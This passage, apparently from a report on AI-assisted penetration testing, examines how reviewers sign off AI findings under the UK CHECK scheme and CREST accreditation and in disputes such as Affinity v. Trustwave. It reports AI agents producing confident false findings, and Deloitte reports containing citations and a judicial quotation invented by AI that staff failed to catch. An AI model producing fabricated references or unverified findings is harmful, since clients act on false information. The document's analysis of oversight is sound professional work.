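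Research on programming has found a similar problem. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The most relevant result for sign-off is that participants' confidence was a poor guide to the security of their code. However, the assistant was an early model that would produce worse code than current ones, and the participants were writing code rather than reviewing findings.

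Better models may make false findings harder to catch, because reviewers expect fewer of them. A reviewer who expects nine findings in ten to be false looks for reasons to reject them, but if only one in fifty is false, she may approve forty-nine in a row and read the next one less carefully.

### Checking the reviewers

Blind reproduction is the most direct remedy. For the invoice finding, the reviewer would receive two test accounts, the request, and the shop's rules on who may read an invoice, but not the model's conclusion or severity rating. Before opening the report, she would record what the server returned and whether customer A was entitled to it. The expert who marked ATOBench's reports worked in a similar way. This method takes longer because the model's explanation often helps a reviewer understand a complicated flaw. A team might reserve it for findings it would rate high or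 critical.

A second reviewer helps if she works independently. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with individuals on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow the aid when it was wrong and to miss problems it did not report. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. Two reviewers who read the same persuasive report and then discuss it may likewise agree on a mistake. They should each write down a verdict before the discussion, as two of the PoVSmith researchers did.

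Sampling can reveal real flaws that a filter has discarded. In the example of 600 candidates, the filter discards 396, of which 12 are real. Checking 40 of the discards at random takes 30 hours and has about a 73% chance of finding at least one real flaw. Finding none would be weak evidence that the filter had lost nothing, but finding three or four would be a good reason to loosen it. A team can also sample approved findings and have someone who has not seen the original verdict try to reproduce them.

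These methods can measure how often a reviewer approves a false finding only if somebody knows the right answer. The team can therefore mix reports it knows to be wrong, called seeds, into the queue and count how many the reviewer approves. Earlier false positives that fooled somebody make better seeds than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. The reviewers should know that seeds exist, but not which reports they are, and somebody has to remove every seed before the client's report goes out. Adding known real flaws would also show whether the reviewer had begun to reject everything doubtful.

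Suppose the team adds 20 false findings to the 204 that passed the filter, which takes 15 more hours, and the reviewer approves four. If she approves the other false candidates at the same rate, about 19 of the 96 will reach the client alongside the 108 real ones, giving a precision of about 85%. But with only 20 seeds, her true approval rate for false findings could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. A team that adds a few seeds every week and pools the results over a year would get a much more reliable estimate.

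## CHECK: a UK government scheme with a named, accountable test leader

Seeded reports can show how often a company's reviewers are wrong, but clients rarely see these figures and have to trust whoever signed the report. In the UK, the NCSC vets some of the people who sign these reports and samples their work. According to the NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, it approves companies through its CHECK scheme to test central government, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure, such as power and water networks. Every CHECK test has a named leader who is accountable for it and signs off the report.

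The government's *IT Health Check (ITHC) supporting guidance* says central government bodies should choose a CHECK company, while others may use alternatives such as services approved by CREST, an industry body with its own rules on AI. *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025), written for the testing firm Pen Test Partners, describes CHECK as mandatory for government and public-sector systems with classified data. Any other organisation can also buy a CHECK test.

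NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets out the scheme's rules. Version 1.1, from November 2024, was still the published edition in December 2025. The NCSC schedules a review every autumn for publication the following February, so a client should check which edition applies to a new test. Version 1.1 has no rules on using AI in a test, so companies have to apply rules written for people and scanners.

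### Who may test

Everyone on a CHECK team must be registered by the NCSC as a Team Leader or Team Member. Both roles require security clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. The title must be at least "Principal" for a Leader and "Practitioner" for a Member. Leaders must be permanent employees, but Members may subcontract to one CHECK company at a time. The Leader in charge must also be qualified in the kind of system being tested. According to CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)*, the qualification covers either web applications or infrastructure, and title holders must pass a technical exam every three years.

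An AI agent cannot hold a title or a clearance, so the team can use it as a tool but cannot include it as a member. A company therefore cannot sell a fully automated service as a CHECK test.

### Three accountable people

The Standard divides accountability between three roles, although one company may use different job titles.

| Role | Accountable for | Duty to check findings |
|---|---|---|
| Service Owner | The company's CHECK service as a whole | None personally, but must make sure staff follow the company's procedures |
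| Technical Lead | The technical quality of the service and its reports | None personally, but must have a working quality-control process |
| Primary CHECK Team Leader | One test, including the team's actions and advice | Must produce the final report to the required standard and sign it off |

If one report contains a false finding, the Primary Team Leader is accountable for it. If reports from several leaders contain the same kind of error, perhaps because they all use the same agent, the fault is more likely to be in the company's quality control, for which the Technical Lead is accountable. The Technical Lead must also act on the NCSC's comments about reports. If the company has a good procedure but nobody follows it, the Service Owner is accountable.

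Paragraph 37(c) allows either the Primary Team Leader or another Team Leader who took part in the test to write the report. The Primary Team Leader must sign it off in both cases, and the report must name the author and the Primary Team Leader. Version 1.1 added the option for another Team Leader to write the report.

A Primary Team Leader who writes the report also signs it off. A second person may still look at it under the company's quality-control process, but the Technical Lead need not read every report, and the Standard does not specify what the process must include. An experienced leader who has accepted an agent's wrong conclusion could therefore write it up and approve it without anyone else repeating the attack.

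The authorship rule is also unclear about AI drafting. A Team Member may not write the report, even one who has a professional title and took part in the test. It would be odd if a model could write it, but the Standard does not define writing. A leader who spent a day correcting a model's draft could fairly call herself the author, but one who only changed the logo and signed it could make the same claim, and the client would see the same two names on both reports.

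### Evidence rules written with scanners in mind

The main protection against false positives is in paragraph 40, which requires testers to "positively confirm the presence of a vulnerability whenever possible" and to avoid generalising. They must also describe the potential impact in the customer's own setting and identify the affected machines, with port numbers where relevant.

The words "whenever possible" make an exception for attacks that would be too dangerous to carry out. If a customer rules out testing a critical component, paragraph 20 requires the company to assess it by other means, such as comparing its version and patch numbers with known flaws. But Kaplan warned that models often match a known flaw to the wrong version or product. The report must disclose the customer's restrictions, but the Standard does not require testers to label each finding they could not confirm. A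 report could therefore give a guess based on a version number the same rating as a demonstrated break-in, without showing that the evidence for them differs.

The Standard also does not define what confirms a weakness. It does not require a proof of concept, steps to reproduce the weakness or the target's unedited response. The rule about hosts works well for an outdated mail server, because an administrator can use the machine and port to locate the problem. For the invoice flaw, a developer would also need the web address, the value the tester changed and the type of account she used.

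The severity rules are better suited to catching an AI system's mistakes. Testers must rate every finding high, medium, low or informational, and may add a CVSS score but not use it in place of the rating. Under paragraph 42, they must combine the technical severity with the harm to the specific customer and any protections already in place. They could not copy Aikido's "high" rating for the photo gallery leak without considering how useful the exposed details were to an attacker.

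Under paragraph 49, testers may use automated tools to cover more of a system, but relying heavily on them "without providing sufficient interpretation" does not meet the standard, because customers rely on the company's interpretation of the results. This paragraph is in the annex on infrastructure testing. The annex on web applications has no equivalent, but paragraph 40 applies to both kinds of testing.

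When the tool is a scanner, a reader can often see that a report breaks this rule because it contains pages of raw output. Cradduck's *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* (2025) reports that NCSC reviews found too many "tool output dumps". An agent's output is harder to recognise because it already includes an explanation, a business impact and a recommended repair. A report could contain plenty of interpretation that no person wrote. The reference to the company's interpretation suggests that such a report should fail, but a reviewer would struggle to detect the problem from the text.

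### An AI-assisted test under these rules

Suppose a government agency runs the application with the invoice pages and hires a CHECK company whose testers use an agent.

The first step is a scoping meeting, where the company must describe its tools so that the agency understands that they are safe and come from trusted sources. The company should mention the agent at this meeting. If the testers want to add another model halfway through, they must discuss it with the agency first. The agency's risk owners must also attend, and the testers can ask them whether colleagues may read each other's invoices.

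Data handling may limit the choice of model more than anything else. Apart from material for the report, no sensitive client data may leave the agency's network, and the report must not contain sensitive data, passwords or personal information. An agent that uses a model on an AI company's servers sends those servers much of what it sees, including any real invoice it opens. The testing company could run the model inside the agency's network, or restrict the agent to test accounts with invented invoices. Using test accounts is the weaker option, because a successful attack may expose data that nobody expected the agent to reach. The testing company also needs a current Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, a UK certificate for basic security controls, for every system that stores or processes information about the test. Read literally, this requirement covers the AI company's servers.

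The testers must try different user roles, so testing from a single administrator account would not be enough. They must test for all obvious weaknesses within the scope, including cross-site scripting, which gives the client some protection against false negatives. The agency and the company must also stay in contact so that both know which tests are under way. This is manageable when a person tries a few attacks an hour, but with an agent that sends hundreds of requests, the two sides would have to agree on categories of attack in advance and log the details.

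The agent then reports that customer A can read B's invoice. To satisfy paragraph 40, a tester should repeat the request from a clean login and check the answer against what the agency said at the scoping meeting. She then sets the severity, taking into account what the invoices contain and whether other controls limit the damage. The Standard does not require her to repeat the request by hand, and a program could do it if a competent person had checked what the program tested.

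At the end of a test, the company must remove anything left behind, such as accounts, scripts and files, as far as possible. Nobody can reliably remove an unreported account that an agent created, so the testers need a full log of the agent's actions, even though no rule requires them to keep one.

### What the signature covers

The Primary Team Leader's signature identifies her as the person accountable to the NCSC and the client for the whole test. She is responsible for her team's conduct and advice and for following the required method, so she could not shift the blame to a tool her team chose. She must also be available throughout the test, so the client has someone to call.

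The signature does not identify who checked each finding. If a report has 40 findings, repeating them at 45 minutes each would take the leader 30 hours. She will probably delegate most of that work, as the Standard permits. A reader cannot tell whether a Team Member reproduced a particular finding, the leader read the agent's log, or nobody looked at it after the agent wrote it up. Whether a report should name a person for every finding is a wider dispute about professional responsibility, but a company could record the checker's name internally without changing who signs.

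The Standard also doesn't require a company to state which AI model it used, what instructions the model received, or which findings and proposed ratings came from the model. The company must describe its tools at the scoping meeting, but the report need not include that description. A later reader, such as a new security manager at the agency, might therefore never learn that the company used AI.

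The NCSC was more open about its own drafting. Two footnotes in version 1.1 attribute the wording behind its definitions of terms such as "port scanning" and "exploitation of vulnerabilities" to pplx-7b-online, a language model from the AI search company Perplexity. The definitions are unremarkable, and the NCSC published them under its own name. With a similar note on a finding, the client would know which model had contributed and to what, but the note would also need to state who checked the result and how.

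Even a company that keeps good records may not have them when a dispute begins. Once the client confirms receipt of the report, the company must either erase all test data or move it to a secure internal store for as long as the law and regulations require. A company that erases the data could destroy the agent's log and the original responses, leaving the client with only the report's description of them. A client who wants to be able to challenge a finding six months later should agree with the company at the scoping stage on what happens to the data.

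### What the NCSC can do about a poor report

CHECK companies must send the NCSC their reports on systems classified below SECRET. For systems at SECRET and above, the customer keeps the report and provides it on request. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* (2024) says that its staff assess each company when it joins and then sample its work at random during the year. Customers can also send feedback to the NCSC at any time. According to Cradduck, the reviews have become more frequent and more detailed, and a Primary Team Leader whose report falls short could lose CHECK status.

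That would hurt the company too, because every test needs a qualified Primary Team Leader, and a small firm may have only one or two. But Cradduck describes it only as a possibility. The Standard contains no scale of penalties for a wrong finding. Members must also follow a separate agreement with the NCSC and a document on working practices.

Under the NCSC's older *Service Provision Guidelines*, which date from when Windows NT was a main area of expertise, the NCSC would first tell a company about its concerns and require it to correct them. It could then monitor the company more closely and, if that failed, start a formal dispute process. A company risked losing its membership if it produced no report, failed to send the NCSC a copy or refused to let the NCSC observe its work. The guidelines did not list a false finding as a reason for losing membership.

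They also provided for NCSC staff to attend some tests in person, which could expose problems that a review of finished reports would miss. A reviewer can tell from the text that a report lacks an executive summary, omits the affected hosts or reads like scanner output, but she cannot tell whether the invoice request worked without the application and the test accounts. The false Host-header report from Aikido would have been hard to reject on its wording alone. For a sample of AI-assisted reports, the NCSC could ask for the agent's log and the evidence behind two or three findings, or ask the company to reproduce those findings while an assessor watches.

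The client may not hear about a bad review either, because the NCSC keeps the results of its quality checks confidential between itself and the company. If a reviewer doubts a finding and the company does not tell the client, the client could keep repairing a flaw that does not exist. The NCSC also uses the reports to track weaknesses across government and infrastructure, so an uncorrected false finding would end up in those figures.

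## CREST: accreditation for penetration testing that uses AI

The CHECK Standard has no rules on AI, but CREST added some to its own standards on 28 July 2026. CREST is an international not-for-profit body that accredits security companies. According to its guidance on "defensible" penetration tests (CREST, 2023), it has accredited penetration testing firms since 2006 and had assessed more than 300 by the end of 2021.

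CHECK requires a named leader with a professional title, whereas CREST mainly assesses the company. Under CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*, individual testers do not need a CREST qualification, as long as the team has enough people with suitable knowledge and competence. This is process accreditation, in which an outside body checks how a company works. A company with good procedures should produce fewer wrong findings, but the accreditation does not measure how many it produces.

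### What 62 providers said about AI

CREST surveyed 62 security providers in 19 countries before writing the new rules. Jones (2026), in *CREST Research*, reports that 69% used AI in penetration testing, 76% had increased their use over the past year, and 85% expected clients to ask about it. In February 2026, CREST discussed the results with senior practitioners at a meeting in Abu Dhabi. The table combines the practitioners' views with the percentages in CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*.

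| Stage of the test | Providers using AI | Views at the Abu Dhabi meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and listing what is on a network | 44% | Suitable for AI, as was checking configurations |
| Testing by autonomous agents | 9% | More caution about core testing and live systems |
| Reporting | 47% | Suitable for drafts and quality checks, with more caution where a report must give high assurance |

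Practitioners got the most from AI in tasks where they could review the output and show evidence for it. Reporting seems to be one of these tasks, but a tester can check a draft only against evidence she has understood herself. If a model has mistaken a failed login for a successful one, as ARTEMIS did, the draft will contain the same mistake.

The providers complained about uneven output, false confidence, and the work needed to check and reproduce results. At the meeting, practitioners also worried about weak audit trails and unclear liability. One of them said, "The AI guard rail is me." This safeguard works only while the person has time to check. Jones adds that AI doesn't lead directly to savings, partly because firms must pay for validation and review.

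If the 62 providers were a random sample, the true share using AI in penetration testing would probably lie between 57% and 79%. But the public summary does not explain how CREST chose them, and firms interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey also covers only about three providers per country, which is too few to compare countries.

The percentages don't all seem to have the same base. The 69% corresponds to 43 of the 62 firms, and the 76% fits 47, so at least four firms apparently increased their use of AI without using it in penetration testing. They may have used it in other services. The 9% matches no whole number out of 62, since five firms would be 8% and six would be 10%, but it would fit four of the 43 firms that used AI in penetration testing. The 47% for reporting fits either base, so it could mean 29 of the 62 firms or 20 of the 43.

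The survey is good evidence that AI was common in professional testing by early 2026 and that few firms let agents test on their own. It is weaker evidence of what clients want, because the 85% figure reflects what providers expected their clients to ask, and CREST sells the accreditation that would answer those questions. Simpson (2026) nevertheless cited the figure as part of "a clear shift in market expectations" when CREST launched the accreditation.

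A later CREST study looked at threat-led testing, in which testers imitate particular attackers, often against banks. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of 26 providers used AI beyond experiments. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered questions about autonomy let AI carry out tests on its own, although one commercial provider did. This sample is even smaller, but it suggests that regulated firms still kept a person in control in late 2026.

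### Nine principles

Participants at the Abu Dhabi meeting also proposed nine principles for using AI in security work. The current text, which CREST last updated on 22 May 2026, covers governance, disclosure, documentation, human control, client data, confidentiality, secure development, suppliers, and what happens if an AI system becomes unavailable. Three of the principles directly affect whether a client can trust a finding.

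Under the second principle, companies should tell clients about AI use that may affect the service, their data, decisions, contractual commitments or risk, and explain its limitations where relevant. A company could do this with a paragraph in the contract. The client would then know that the company used AI in the test, but not which findings the AI produced.

The third principle covers records. Companies should document how they reach conclusions and how they validate and review their work, keep their use of AI traceable, and retain records for outside checks "where appropriate". A company could document its review process without recording each review. For the invoice finding, it might have a written policy that a tester repeats every AI-assisted attack, but no record of whether anyone repeated this one, from which account and with what result. The word "traceable" suggests that companies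 should record each review, but the principle does not list what they must record.

Under the fourth principle, "suitably competent personnel" oversee AI, including autonomous agents, by reviewing its output, challenging its decisions and intervening where needed. The principle doesn't define competence or require anyone to repeat an attack. In the mammography experiment, competence alone did not prevent radiologists' errors.

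The text repeatedly qualifies its nine principles with phrases such as "where appropriate" and "where relevant", so the same principles can apply to a firm that uses a chatbot to edit its writing and to one that runs AI agents in a client's network. These qualifiers also make it hard to show that a firm has broken a principle.

### From the charter to Domain 7 and Annex B

In June, CREST invited companies to sign an AI Charter. More than 70 had signed by 9 July (Poireault, 2026, *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*), and more than 100 by the end of the month. Signing commits a company to very little. The charter's principles include promises such as "We document our AI use", but CREST asks signatories only to recognise the principles as a practical foundation and to help shape trustworthy services, so a company could truthfully say it supports them without keeping any records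 of validation.

The accreditation is meant to turn such support into something an assessor can check. CREST added two parts to its standards. Domain 7, "Responsible AI Use", belongs to the general company requirements and covers how a company governs and oversees AI and how open it is about using it. Annex B, "AI-Enabled Penetration Testing", is an optional part of the penetration testing standard for companies that use AI in their tests.

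CREST emails its standards to people who fill in a form, and its public pages only summarise these two additions. The table shows those summaries next to the principles that Simpson says the additions build on.

| Subject | CREST's summaries of the additions | The AI principles |
|---|---|---|
| Review of AI-assisted findings | AI should enhance professional judgement, under professional supervision | Competent people review output and challenge decisions |
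| Competence | No specific qualification mentioned | "Suitably competent", without a definition |
| Audit trail | Not mentioned | AI use is traceable, with records kept where appropriate |
| Scope | AI use is controlled and authorised | AI stays within the scope agreed with the client, where relevant |
| Sign-off | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Evidence or a named checker for each finding | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

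The full requirements may well be stricter than the summaries. Solusec (2026), an accredited firm, says in a press release that the assessment covers whether a provider keeps "a qualified human directing and validating the work". The firm's own description does not specify whether that person must check every finding or only supervise the test. A buyer who needs evidence and a named checker for each finding should read Annex B before assuming that the accreditation guarantees either.

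### What an applicant has to show

CREST's public pages don't list the records an applicant must submit for the AI module. In the ordinary process, a company submits one application about the company as a whole, including staff vetting, contractors, quality procedures, information security and complaint handling, and then applies separately for each service. For penetration testing, CREST reviews how the company prepares and scopes a test, carries it out, completes the work afterwards, and stores or destroys the resulting documents.

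*Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard* (King, 2025) describes in more detail the standard to which CREST later added Annex B. King writes for Sentrium, a testing firm whose director worked on the standard. The standard requires companies to have quality checks on their reports, a defined system for rating severity, and "an effective blend of automated and manual techniques". Read literally, the last requirement would exclude a service that did no manual testing.

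Synack (2026), accredited since 2019, says it must renew its accreditation every year and undergo a full audit of its methods, data security and technical operations every three years. A company whose testing depends on AI might change models several times between full audits, so the annual renewal would have to pick up any change in how its staff check the results.

### What sign-off meant in CREST's 2023 guidance

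The guidance on a "defensible" test describes in more detail what CREST has expected from reports. CREST wrote it in June 2023 for clients who want a test whose conduct would withstand a legal challenge. It sets no rules for AI and applies only to tests sold under that name.

The guidance divides a test into scoping, delivery and sign-off. Each person involved must have a CREST identification number and have signed the code of conduct within the past twelve months. An AI agent could therefore be a tool in such a test, but a person would have to be responsible for each phase.

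Either a suitably skilled person or a company officer may sign off. The signer confirms that the test followed the company's approved method and covered the agreed scope, with any constraints documented, but does not confirm that the findings are true. Suppose a company's method requires a tester to read the agent's log before accepting a finding. If she reads the log of the invoice attack but misses that the browser was still logged in as customer B, the company has followed its method. The officer could sign honestly even though the finding lacks valid evidence.

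The rules on reports offer better protection. A report should contain enough information for the client to "understand and replicate the issue themselves". It should also include a timeline of the main activities. Logs should be available on request, showing changed accounts, programs the testers ran, and successful and failed attempts to gain access. CREST's guidance is stronger than the CHECK Standard on steps to reproduce a weakness. With the log of the invoice test, the client's developers could see which account had sent the request and would have a good chance of spotting the mistake.

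The guidance calls these expectations a minimum for compliance but defines "should" as a recommendation, which makes them less firm. The report lists the identification numbers of the people who scoped and delivered the test, but doesn't link anyone to a particular finding. If five testers took part, the client could not tell which of them had checked the invoice.

### The first ten accredited firms

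No firm held the AI accreditation when it opened, although more than 50 CREST members had begun the process. Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, expected the first firm to qualify within a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. He said waiting a few more months would have made the launch less meaningful.

By early September, within about six weeks of the launch, ten firms had qualified: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the firms, and Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing* reports that they span seven countries. Six weeks is long enough to review policies and sample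 records, but too short to track how often a firm's AI-assisted findings turn out to be wrong.

Packetlabs, one of the ten, has described its approach in some detail. Kucinic, its vice-president of operations, says in *What CREST’s New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity* that testers directly supervise the firm's use of AI and that the firm keeps client data out of public AI services. He is promoting the firm's services. He also says the firm writes these commitments into its statements of work, so a client can point to them if something goes wrong. He writes that qualified professionals should validate AI output before it goes into a report, but doesn't say whether they repeat the attack or read the model's description of it.

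CREST has since opened another accreditation, Security Testing of AI, which buyers could easily confuse with this one. It is for companies that test other organisations' AI systems, such as chatbots, whether or not the testers use AI themselves. IoT Insider reports that applicants for the new accreditation must produce evidence to support their testing conclusions. CREST's public summaries of Annex B do not mention a comparable requirement. CREST also plans AI requirements for other services, including incident response and threat-led testing.

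### Complaints and discipline

Benson argues for accreditation over a voluntary charter mainly because CREST can enforce accreditation. CREST's existing complaints and disciplinary processes cover the AI requirements, as Sims also reports in *CREST introduces inaugural AI additions to cyber security standards*. An accredited company signs a code of conduct and warrants that its tests will follow the method CREST assessed. If that method requires a tester to validate every AI-assisted finding, and the company's log shows that nobody looked at the invoice finding, the client can complain that the company broke a specific commitment. The company would not have made that commitment under the charter alone.

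CREST can then investigate, and its *Code of Conduct* (2024) gives it the right to make a member change its policies and procedures, which could prevent the same mistake in later tests. This helps clients, who rarely have the access or expertise to inspect a testing company themselves. Accreditation also gives the company a reason to keep good records, since it may need them to answer a complaint.

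A mistake can lead to a complaint only if somebody notices it. A client who receives a false finding may pay a developer to repair the supposed flaw, and a misleading retest may then seem to confirm the repair. A missed flaw is even less likely to lead to a complaint. A low number of complaints would therefore be weak evidence that a company's reports were accurate.

A company can also report a false finding without breaking any rule. If its method requires a competent person to review each finding and the reviewer approves a false one in good faith, the company has done what it promised. The client may still have good reason to be angry, but a complaint about process would be hard to win.

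### Accreditation without error rates

CREST's public statements about the AI accreditation do not include any false-positive or false-negative rates. A buyer comparing two accredited firms cannot tell whether one sends clients five times as many false findings as the other, and both firms could describe their checks as validation by a qualified person.

CREST would have good reasons not to publish rates from ordinary client work. A firm that tests neglected applications would have higher precision than an equally careful firm that tests well-maintained ones. Missed flaws would be even harder to count. Firms might also stop reporting doubtful but important findings to protect their figures.

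Giving every applicant the same practical test would avoid most of these problems. CREST could have each firm test the same application and review the same batch of candidate findings, seeded with false ones, then count the errors in the finished report. If a firm rejected 30 out of 30 false findings, its true rate of approving similar ones would probably be below 10%.

CREST already applies similar reasoning to individuals. According to its 2023 guidance, exams without practical lab work are less effective at measuring whether someone can carry out a penetration test, and CREST does not accept them for people who deliver these tests. Likewise, reviewing a company's procedures is probably less effective than a practical test at measuring how well its agents and reviewers work together, since procedures that look sound on paper may work badly under pressure.

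The result of a practical test would apply only to the models and staff the firm used that day, and the firm might replace the model a month later. A rule that a tester must reproduce each finding still applies after such a change. CREST could repeat the test at each annual renewal, but a firm that updated its agents every month would use untested versions for most of the year.

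## Who answers for a wrong result: professional and legal responsibility

Even a firm that did well in a practical test would sometimes send a client a wrong finding, which might cost the client money. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published court ruling or disciplinary decision about a wrong result from an AI-assisted penetration test. Disputes over such results may have happened in private, since testing contracts are usually confidential and many complaints end in a settlement.

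The closest public records involve work other than AI-assisted security testing. A casino company sued a security firm over the firm's investigation of a break-in, years before testers used language models. The consultancy Deloitte used AI in a report for the Australian government, but that report reviewed a welfare system.

### Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave

Affinity Gaming ran eleven casinos in four US states. On 24 October 2013 it learned of fraud on customers' credit cards, and a week later it hired Trustwave to investigate, according to the Nevada federal district court's order in *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc*. Card companies such as Visa usually require a business in this position to hire an approved investigator. *Casino Owner Sues Cybersecurity Services Provider, Alleging Botched Response to Data Breach*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the card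 companies mainly want to know how the breach happened and which cards it exposed, while the client may expect the investigator to fix everything.

In January 2014, Trustwave reported that it had contained the breach. Three months later, Ernst & Young noticed suspicious activity during a penetration test of Affinity's systems. Affinity then hired another security firm, Mandiant, which found that attackers could still get in through a "backdoor", a hidden way into the network. Affinity was complaining about a false negative from an investigation, not from a penetration test.

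According to JD Supra's *Can a Third-Party Vendor Be Left Holding the Bag After a Breach?* (2016), Affinity claimed that Trustwave had failed to review the remote-access logs, missed malware on the servers, and ignored an open connection to an outside system. It also alleged that Trustwave had called the backdoor "inert" while attackers were using it. Affinity wanted its fees back, along with Mandiant's fees, the cost of replacing stolen cards, legal costs and punitive damages. Trustwave denied the allegations.

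The main contract dispute was over scope. Trustwave argued that it had agreed to examine only certain parts of the network that handled card data, according to JD Supra's *Trustwave Case Highlights Cyber-Risk to Professional Service Providers* (2016). Trustwave's own report defined the initial scope as ten servers and systems, plus physical security and network layout. Affinity replied that it had set no limits and had relied on Trustwave to decide what to examine. MalwareJake (2016), a blogger who also investigates breaches, thought ten machines might have been enough to begin with, but argued that once Trustwave found malware, it should have checked the rest of the network for it. He recommends keeping a written record of any discussion about widening the scope.

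Trustwave asked the court to dismiss the whole case. On 30 September 2016, Chief Judge Gloria Navarro let about half the claims continue.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | Affinity alleged a contract, a breach and a loss |
| Fraud, including lying to win the contract | Continues | Affinity identified specific statements as false |
| Constructive fraud, a breach of a relationship of trust | Continues | Affinity alleged that it depended on Trustwave's expertise |
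| Deceptive trade practices | Continues | The claim might succeed if the contract proved invalid and Nevada law applied |
| Breach of good faith | Dismissed, may refile | The allegation was too general |
| Gross negligence | Dismissed, may refile | Affinity alleged no duty beyond the contract, nor that the harm was foreseeable |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Dismissed, may refile | Affinity left out required elements |
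| Declaration that Trustwave was liable | Dismissed permanently | This is a remedy and not a separate claim |

At this stage the judge had to assume that Affinity's factual allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that Trustwave did anything wrong. Mealey's (2016) reported that Affinity filed an amended complaint on 21 October. There seems to be no later published ruling on who was at fault.

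The dismissed claims show why a client buying a test has to rely mainly on what the contract promises. Nevada restricts lawsuits over careless work when the only loss is money, and so does Delaware, whose law the contract specified. Delaware makes an exception for businesses that supply information for use in business transactions, but Affinity had not alleged that it applied. Penetration testers sell almost entirely information, so a client might argue that the exception covers them, but a clear promise in the contract would be safer.

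### Deloitte's fabricated references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for A$440,000 to review the computer system behind its penalties for welfare recipients. In a letter published as the Department of Finance's *Deloitte Letter* (2025), the firm described three uses of AI. The department had agreed to the first, a ChatGPT-based tool that analysed program code. After finishing the review, Deloitte's staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI system, to shorten a summary of a court case and complete and format the citations.

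The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books that their supposed author had never written and a journal article that does not appear to exist, and it gave another article the wrong title. A journalist asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about these citations on 22 August, in an email released with the department's *Urgent response requested* (2025). The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal judge, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher who had alerted the media, told the Associated Press that he immediately found one of the books suspicious. He considered the invented quotation more serious because the report was effectively an audit of the department's legal compliance.

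Deloitte said its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Searching a library catalogue for each title would probably have exposed the invented books, just as searching curl's code exposed the invented function. The staff may have been less careful because formatting citations seems harmless. Penetration testers face a similar risk if they ask a model to tidy a report after they have validated the findings. The model could change a version number or add a plausible CVE number, so somebody should check the final text against the evidence again.

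Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, the client department's deputy secretary, disputed this, writing that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but never attributed them to AI. She asked the firm to correct its statement. She also demanded that it return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte refunded that amount, about 22% of the contract's value, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

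Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September and stood by its findings and recommendations. Its covering letter listed a new passage in the methodology about the code-analysis tool, which the department had approved. It listed no similar addition about the tools that had produced the false citations, so a reader of the new passage could easily blame the code-analysis tool for them.

On 14 October, the firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) and took responsibility for a failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". Six weeks earlier, the firm had written that staff had reviewed the output in accordance with its training and policies. The partner in charge was leaving by December, after Deloitte had indicated that it would take disciplinary action, according to a newspaper story reproduced in Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits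 over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The review directed by Deloitte's chief risk officer had therefore left some errors.

A second client, Western Australia's government, was tougher. It had paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a report on merging universities. In one scenario, the report wrongly totalled costs of A$514 million and A$145 million as A$399 million, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*. The report also contained invented references, though AI may not have caused the arithmetic errors. The state demanded a full refund and suspended Deloitte from most of its public contracts for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte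 Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. The suspension could easily cost a large consultancy more than the refund.

### Checking, answering, paying and repairing

Responsibility for a wrong result includes doing the check, answering for its quality, paying for the harm and deciding what to repair. In the federal Deloitte affair, these duties fell to different parties. The firm's staff checked the citations, its chief executive answered for the failure, the firm repaid part of the fee, and the department decided whether to keep relying on the recommendations.

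Two invented disputes at the online shop show how this could work in penetration testing. In the first, an agent misreads an error page and reports that anybody can run commands on the payment server. The tester approves the finding, and the shop closes for a day to replace the server. In the second, the testers test with only an administrator account and miss the invoice flaw. Months later, a customer downloads thousands of other people's invoices.

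| | False positive closes the shop | Missed flaw exposes invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the check | The tester should have repeated the attack | The tester should have tried two customer accounts |
| Answering for quality | The testing firm | The testing firm, unless the shop refused to provide the accounts |
| Paying for the harm | The firm if it was careless, up to the contract's limit, and the shop for the rest | The same, if a competent test would have prevented the loss |
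| Deciding what to repair | The shop, relying on the firm's evidence and advice | The shop, but it could not repair a flaw it did not know about |

The tool supplier isn't in the table because it normally contracts with the testing firm, not the shop. The supplier should answer to the firm for faults in the tool and any promises it made about accuracy. The firm still has to answer to the shop, because it chose the tool and sold the result. If the shop buys a test directly from an AI testing company, that company is both the supplier and the testing firm.

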